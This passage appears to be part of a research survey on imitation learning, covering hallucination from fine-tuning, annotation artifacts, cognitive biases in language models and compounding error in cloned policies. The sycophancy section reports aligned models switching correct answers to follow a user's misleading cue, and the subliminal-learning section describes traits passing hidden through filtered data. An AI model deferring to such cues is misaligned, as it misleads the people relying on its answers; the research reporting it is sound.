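The remedy uses an instrument, which is something observable that helps predict the current situation but has no connection to the current noise. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the history. They assume that the noise simply adds to the demonstrator's action, and that noise from *k* steps ago is independent of noise now. They then look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

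$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ is the history up to now and $h_{t-k}$ is the history up to *k* steps ago. Among all moments with the same $h_{t-k}$, the differences between the recorded actions and the policy's actions must average to zero. The method did better than earlier causal methods on a ticket-pricing task and several simulated robots. It works less well when the noise lasts longer, because a more distant past is less informative about the present.

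A doctor may respond to how ill a patient really is, while the data contain only imperfect proxies, such as vital signs and laboratory values. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, point out that a clone should normally use these proxies, but that they can mislead it in a hospital that calibrates its devices differently.

Their method uses the measurements during training to work out how the hidden condition affects the doctor's choices. It assumes that a measurement depends only on the hidden condition, and that the patient's earlier observed state affects the doctor's action only through the current state and the hidden condition. On partly simulated data from real patients, the resulting policy withstood such changes better than plain clones. But the policy does not use the measurements when choosing actions. For each observed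 state, it picks the action the doctor would choose most often across all patients, so it cannot adjust treatment to how ill a particular patient is.

**Leaving out misleading inputs.** *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a version of Zhang and colleagues' test to long tasks. In one, an ant-like robot must cross a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner's only guide to direction is a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. A clone that uses the compass learns to turn when the wind blows a certain way, and turns into walls when the wind changes. The test excludes the compass and keeps inputs such as position and joint angles.

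Choosing the right inputs was not enough on long tasks. The table shows the success rates of two earlier causal methods as a percentage of the expert's.

| Task | Steps in a successful run | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | About 300 | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Ant, large maze | About 700 | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | More than 1,000 | 30.8% | 0% |

The cloned policy started out well, but its small errors compounded even without the compass. Tagor and colleagues combined the input selection with inverse reinforcement learning, which lets the learner practice in the environment, and reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Methods that used every input almost never succeeded. But the researchers designed the tasks to mislead such methods and gave their own program the causal graph.

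### When the person writing the answer knows more than the model

A person who writes an example answer for a language model may follow the sensible rule of stating a fact if they know it. The model is trained on the question and the answer, but not on what the writer knew. If the model has not already learned the fact, the example trains it to answer confidently when it could only guess. Several researchers suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to state false things fluently.

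Ortega and colleagues describe a related problem in conversation. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos instead, but when asked again, the chatbot still says cheeseburgers. In human text, a sentence about the menu usually comes from someone who has seen it. A model that treats its own earlier sentence the same way is using its guess as evidence of what's on the menu. The argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how often this happens.

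In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question with ten different prompts and collected both the model's top answers and random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and divided the rest into three levels by how well the model knew them. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

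The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, they did a lot of harm. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly when training stopped early, and 25.8% after 50 passes. On the questions it had known best beforehand, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

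A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples that the model had learned. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as further evidence that the model was learning a general habit of answering without knowledge.

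Another experiment replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", using a training set that was half unknown. When training stopped early, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% for ordinary training, and it did not fall with further training. But because the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%. The share it got wrong fell more, from 57% to about 22%.

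Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later challenged the idea that a habit of guessing explains the loss of known facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they reproduced the effect in other models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known well. They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known any of these facts, so a habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases.

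With a million invented facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of name and found that the damage grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places. They conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about cities like Milan. Penalizing the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier version cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

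This experiment measured whether a model forgets what it knew, but not how it responds to questions about things it never knew. Copying the writers' confidence should matter most for those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes an earlier finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Stick to What You Know*. They started with 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers, and split each answer into separate claims. To test whether Qwen 3 4B, the model they planned to train, could consistently recall each factual claim, they had another model write five questions about it. They then made three versions of the training data with different shares of known claims, but the same prompts and 302 refusals in each.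 After training a model on each version, they asked each one for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported share of claims | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. A likely reason is that the answers in its training data stated only facts the model had already learned, so it could use its own knowledge in place of the writer's to predict when to answer and when to refuse. Replacing half the known claims with unknown ones removed nearly all of this benefit. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, and the answers in the three versions differed somewhat in length.

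The more cautious model gave fewer correct facts in total. When Becker and colleagues tested their full method on questions about invented concepts, the model correctly refused 66.3% of them, compared with 43.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a smaller share of its refusals were justified, 71.4% compared with 79.0%.

Training after the imitation stage can also make a model more cautious. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of another model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims had support. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it refused to write 229, and the share of claims with support rose to 51.8%.

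## Do models trained on human judgments and text inherit rules of thumb?

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes how a staff member named Franglen studied the way the admissions staff chose candidates and wrote a program to do the same. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

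The program lowered the scores of women and of people with non-European names, whatever their academic records. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Two lecturers reported the program in 1986, and the Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. The school accepted the finding and revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

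Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand, so this was not machine learning, but it shows that a faithful copy of human judgment can include the judges' biases. Franglen judged the program by how well it matched the panel, much as one would judge a model trained by behavioral cloning, and by that standard marking down women made it more accurate. The school also hoped the program would make selection more consistent. It may have, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did, but consistency doesn't remove a bias that the selectors share.

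Lowry and Macpherson suggest that people who turn away doctors with foreign names may be using the name as a rough guide to how well the doctor speaks English. At St George's this guide was useless, because everyone who applied on the British form would have had good English. It is unclear from the editorial whether the selectors knew they were marking these applicants down, so the rule may not have been tacit.

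### Writing habits that became cues

Most models of human judgment now learn from examples, and the examples reflect the habits of the people who write them. Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

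Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that workers had developed quick ways to write sentences based on a given premise. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To contradict the premise, they added a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, where a sample answer described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

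Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, which should have made the task impossible. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. They labeled the examples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", then retested three leading models on each group. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, so the cues may not account for the whole gap.

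A worker who adds "not" to contradict a premise is using a rule of thumb for writing sentences. The model uses the rule in reverse, inferring the label from the word, much as the cloned autopilot set its thrust from its airspeed. A person judging whether two sentences conflict would not rely on the word "not" alone, so for the model's task the word is a nuisance correlate, even though it comes from a shortcut that people really use.

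A related shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. This works when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, HANS has five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples generated from each template.

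Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT (then one of the best), were nearly always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Few examples in the MNLI training data contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so training did little to correct it. In a dataset of about 400,000 examples, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation. Workers' writing habits probably contributed to this imbalance too. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the implied hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise,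 compared with 0.2% of the others, and suggested that workers had often just deleted words from the premise.

Habits also vary from one writer to the next. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Telling a BERT model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three, for instance from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. The model could also recognize many of the most productive writers from their sentences alone.

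When Geva and colleagues tested the model on groups of OpenBookQA writers whose work was not in the training data, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of examples. For the most productive writers, moving a small share of their examples into the training set raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so the drop came mainly from a lack of training on how they wrote, not from harder questions. The effects were much weaker on MNLI, which had 380 writers and so depended less on any one of them. A held-out test that uses the same writers as the training data would not reveal the problem.

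### What current models do with the cues

Small models trained on MNLI still behave as they did in 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS examples where the two sentences share words but the first doesn't imply the second. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models labeled 94.7% of HANS examples as implied, although only half are.

Most people now use large language models without training them for this task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them by deleting words that a reader would need. They measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survived:

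$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{changed}}$ are the scores before and after the deletion, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa, an older model, scored 87.8% on MNLI, where guessing scores 33.3%. With all the nouns removed, $R$ was 72, so the model still answered about 73% of the questions correctly.

When nouns were removed, the seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The writers of ANLI had tried to fool strong models, which left less room for familiar cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but it was the only reasoning model tested and answered only 400 questions per task.

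The models might have recognized MNLI questions from their training data instead of using cues. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples, mostly from text published after September 1, 2026. Some imitated the MNLI style and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. When the researchers instead removed the function words that carry many of the cues, such as negations, the advantage reversed.

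Current models can therefore still use the cues that writers leave behind. But a model that can guess the answer from a damaged sentence may not rely on the same cues when it can read the whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such tests are better evidence about the dataset than about the model.

### Biases that resemble people's

Text also records people's judgments, which contain systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. *CogBias* (2026) expresses a common view that human text is full of such biases and models learn from it.

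Researchers test for a bias by giving a model two versions of the same question. One version might ask what share of a budget to allocate, and the other might first ask whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's usually do.

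Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training produces these biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two datasets of instructions and answers, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores if the biases came from the fine-tuning data, whereas models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

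The scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well separated the groups are, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset 0.028 and random groups 0.014. Even the best grouping was loose, partly because changing only the random seed altered some of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

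This is good evidence that something fixed before fine-tuning shapes a model's biases, but it may not be human error in the text. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of the text. One of the biases is judging whether an argument is valid partly by one's beliefs about the world. On one measure of this bias, the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50, but the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32, the opposite of the human pattern.

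Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about another group of errors, those caused by misleading cues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with cues such as a user saying they believe the answer is C, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted how often a model that had been right without the cue switched to the answer the cue suggested.

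| Model | Switches after pretraining only | Switches after instruction and alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the pretrained model almost never followed the cue. These results are counts, so a pretrained model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to switch, but that could hardly explain differences this large.

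The two sets of results may be compatible. Itzhak and colleagues reported scores for three biases both before and after fine-tuning, and the pretrained models they examined also scored near zero on these. Most of the biases appeared only after fine-tuning, in a direction that depended on the pretrained model. Pretraining may therefore create a tendency that later training brings out. Gupta and colleagues looked for such a tendency inside the pretrained models and found only weak traces, so this explanation fits their cues less well. The effects of those cues seem to come mostly from later training.

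Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage of its training. They studied preferences among equally good answers rather than errors of judgment. When asked 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned model always named the monarch. It also chose the monarch in 93% of everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and they call this a deep bias. When asked for a random number, the model gave 42 in 73% of samples but in only 13% of scenarios, so this bias is shallow.

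| Training stage | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep biases were nearly as common after pretraining as at the end of training, while shallow biases became almost five times as common over that period. The fine-tuned model's favorite answer matched the pretrained model's in 62.3% of the deepest cases and 20.7% of the shallowest. This suggests that single-wording tests, which pick up both kinds of bias, can overstate how much later training shapes a model's most stable habits. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of the biased answers to a particular fine-tuning example.

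### Inherited, or made independently?

Even a bias that clearly comes from pretraining may not be copied from people, because a person and a model can make the same mistake when they face the same problem. In ordinary text, for example, a number that appears just before a question is often related to the answer. A model trained to predict text should learn to use such numbers, even if no writer it learned from was prone to anchoring. People may have learned to use them for the same reason.

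A model's design can also produce a bias. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists human text and human raters, who reward answers they like during later training, as sources of bias. It adds that in most language models each word can draw only on earlier words, which can make the order of information matter whatever the training data contain. People are also sensitive to order, but the resemblance would be a coincidence if the model's sensitivity came from its design.

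Bayes' rule shows how much a shared error reveals about its origin:

$$\frac{P(\text{inherited} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{inherited})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{inherited})}{P(\text{independent})}$$

Suppose a model's bias seems equally likely to have come from copying people or from some other source. If a model that copied people would show anchoring 90% of the time, and one that didn't would show it 75% of the time, finding anchoring raises the odds of copying only from 1 to 1 to 1.2 to 1. Nothing about choosing a random number favors 42, however. If a model that copied people would still have a 90% chance of preferring 42, but one with no one to copy would have only a 1% chance, finding that preference raises the odds to 90 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why an arbitrary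 quirk is much better evidence of copying than a sensible mistake.

The direction of a model's bias also bears on whether the model inherited it from people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions covering six biases, with 12,350 calls in all. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five questions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. The availability heuristic (judging things that come easily to mind as more likely) did not appear.

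A model that simply copied human judgment should not err in the opposite direction. However, human text also contains much advice on avoiding these biases, so a model could have learned to overcorrect. Kraishan tested only finished models, so later training could also have hidden an inherited bias. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Telling them to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but this could have been chance.

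A direct test would be to pretrain the same model twice, once on text that contains a particular human error and once on text that doesn't. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining a model on different texts but judged it too expensive. Without such a test, the evidence that models inherit cues from language-inference data is stronger than the evidence that they inherit anchoring, because researchers can identify the sentences that contain the cues and the habits of the people who wrote them.

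### When the demonstrator is another model

Much training data now comes from models. This makes inheritance easier to study because researchers can give the demonstrator a trait and see whether the learner acquires it. Some of the traits that pass between models are visible in the text. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that inference examples written by models also contain cues that reveal the label. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on people's, which suggests that models share writing habits.

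Pretraining data can carry such habits too. The developers of Qwen 2.5 used earlier, fully trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be why the pretrained Qwen model followed misleading cues when the others did not, though their experiment could not test the idea.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on the rest without showing it the instruction. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked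 for its favorite animal.

The love of cats seems to be a side effect of matching the teacher's numbers. Unlike the brake-light rule, it is not a method the teacher needs for its task. Nief and colleagues cite work that traces the effect to the few digits that the teacher and an ordinary copy of the model would predict differently. When researchers excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared. Another hypothesis is that some numbers and words are linked inside the model, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

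A short calculation shows why a shared starting model could matter. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the trait amounts to a small change Δ in the teacher's weights. Let $J$ describe how small changes in the weights alter the model's output for a given prompt. One small training step that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs then changes the student's weights by about

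$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the prompt is only about numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and this guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also doesn't show that the movement is large enough to change what the student says about animals. When the trait comes from an instruction, as it does here, the argument applies only if the instruction acts much like a small change in the weights.

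In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used Qwen 2.5 7B as both teacher and student and trained it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and the best size differed between animals. When they trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared. They found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

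The surrounding text also had to be similar in training and testing. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place, but was 12.9% when that instruction was removed at test time. For cats and eagles, switching on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction restored most of the effect.

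Judging by these results, subliminal learning is an unreliable way for a trait to spread, at least in open models. But Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same limits apply.

A person and a model share no starting weights, so the calculation gives no reason to expect this kind of transfer from human demonstrators. A habit like adding "not" to contradict a sentence is visible in the sentences, so a researcher can look for it. But when a model trains on the output of another version of itself, filtering out every visible sign of a trait may not stop the model from learning it.

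## What happens when an inherited rule meets a case it does not fit?

Suppose the clone that brakes for brake lights approaches a fallen branch. No lights come on, so it keeps its speed. A second later the branch is closer than any obstacle in the recordings, because the driver had always slowed down or steered away by then. The clone has no examples of what to do at that distance and speed. It may swerve too far, turning the car to an angle that the recordings don't contain either. The brake-light rule causes only the first mistake, and the later ones happen because the clone is in situations the driver never reached. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same sequence in robots.

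### How quickly errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the task. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the reasoning in outline. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone makes an error at step $t$. Assume the worst, which is that after one error the clone never gets back on track and every later step is wrong too. An error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

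$$T\varepsilon_1 + (T-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error rate per step. The inequality holds because none of the multipliers is larger than $T$.

With the earlier figures of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread. The sum on the left reaches 10 only if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 10% chance of an error there and none later. If every step carries the same risk, the sum is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, and the figure if errors did not spread to 0.2.

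These averages combine very uneven runs. In the version with equal risks, the clone makes no errors in about 90% of its runs and gets about half of the steps wrong in the rest. An evaluator who watches five runs will probably see no errors.

Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. The extra cost is much lower in problems where mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The clone's extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. For a car that drifts slightly within its lane, $u$ might equal three wrong steps, which gives 0.3 in the example. For a kart that falls off a floating track, $u$ could be as large as the rest of the race. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which a held-out test doesn't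 measure.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning method can keep error from growing with the square of $T$, the number of steps, in every environment, even if the learner can practice and ask the expert questions. In the hardest environments, the learner will sometimes reach a state it has never seen, and it can't know what the expert would do there or how to get back. If the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to each action and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the growth falls to $T^{1.5}$. For 100 steps, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

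In the bound, $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator, and disagreements are not always errors. For the hypothetical clone that agrees with its driver on 98% of decisions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. Over 100 decisions the bound is 200, more than the number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing. If the driver follows the brake-light rule even in cases it does not fit, a perfect copy has an $\varepsilon$ of zero, and the bound guarantees only that the copy does as well as the driver.

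### When the square does not apply

Later work found conditions under which long tasks are no harder to copy than short ones. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 theorem about cloning with the negative-logarithm loss. Adding up this loss over the steps of a run is equivalent to fitting the probability of the whole run. Suppose the expert's policy is one of $|\Pi|$ candidates and the learner has $n$ recorded runs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

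$$D^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D^2$ measures how much the clone's runs differ from the expert's, and is zero if they have the same distribution. The length of the task does not appear, so with a million candidates, 10,000 runs and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the right side is about 0.003 whether a run has 10 steps or 1,000. But the policy has to use the same weights at every step, because with separate weights for each step, the number of candidates would grow with the length of the task.

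The loss from a failed run must also stay limited. In the 100-step example, the chance of at least one error during a run is about 10%. If a failed run loses one point, as when a grader marks a math answer right or wrong, the average loss is about 0.1 points. If it can lose a point at every step, the average loss can reach 10 points, as before.

The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. It can't if, for example, the expert uses the history and the clone sees only the current situation, or if a driver responds to sirens and the clone has no microphone. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can grow with length again when this assumption fails. The best policy available to the learner may be close to the expert's, but cloning can pick one whose $D^2$ is larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to $T$.

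Experts' random slips cause another problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how many recordings a learner needs to match how the expert would act without slips. If the expert slips in a fraction $\eta$ of steps, the number grows by a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task. With slips in 5% of steps, the factor is about 190 for a 100-step task and about 32,000 for a 200-step task. One way to see why is that fewer than 1% of the recorded 100-step runs would contain no slips.

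Sriraman and colleagues show that the learner can avoid this explosion by acting and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. When the learner doesn't know how the expert makes mistakes, their guarantee holds only if the expert gives the right action more often than any single wrong one. A tacit rule violates this condition. A driver who never brakes for unlit obstacles gives the wrong answer every time, so asking again only reinforces the mistake.

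The theorem also works best for choices between separate options, such as words or chess moves. Steering angles and joint positions vary continuously, so a clone can come close to the expert's action but almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away without correction.

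The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert well. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors grow there. In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained by plain behavior cloning eventually did worse than random actions.

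The result applies to clones that are smooth and choose each action from the current state alone, with at most a simple kind of randomness. Diffusion policies and policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares growth rates of $2^T$ for single actions and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions. When $T$ is 10 steps, single actions give 1,024 and chunks of five give 36.

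### Cars that steer toward the next marker

By this reasoning, a cloned driver should drift further from its lane the longer it drives. Several leading clones in CARLA, a driving simulator, did not. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) attributes this to the way the clones received their route, as a series of markers in the center of the lane, on average 30 meters apart. Whenever a car drifted, it steered toward the next marker, which brought it back to the center and canceled the accumulated error.

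Jaeger and colleagues tested this by training one clone with markers and another with commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The clone with markers completed 84% of its routes on average and never left the route, while the clone with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometer. When the researchers forced cars with markers out of their lane, the planned paths pointed straight at the nearest marker.

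The demonstrator was a program that followed a planned path along the center of the lane. It did not steer toward the markers, but its path always passed through them, so the shortcut gave almost the same steering in the recordings. When a marker is on the far side of a bend, however, a car that heads straight for it cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show two different clones planning a path into the opposing lane this way.

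One of those clones, TransFuser, produced a map of the road as a side task, and the map was quite accurate even when the planned path left the lane. The network had extracted the information it needed from the camera and laser scanner, but the part that planned the path relied on the marker instead. When that part was changed to keep track of where things were, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer.

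*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports two remaining failures in an improved version of TransFuser. If the marker was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the car no longer planned a coherent path. If the marker was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered sharply toward it and ignored other traffic. These failures occurred even in clear weather with few other cars, so poor visibility could not explain them.

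Nguyen and colleagues made three changes, each added to the one before. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| Version | Score on long routes (about 2 km) | Score on short routes (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Demonstrator limited to what the clone can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Marker combined with the scene earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
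| Three markers instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The first change dealt with hidden cues, because the original demonstrator had reacted to pedestrians that the clone's cameras could not see. The other two made the clone rely less on the marker. On the long routes, the gain from using three markers is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the evidence for that change is stronger on the short routes.

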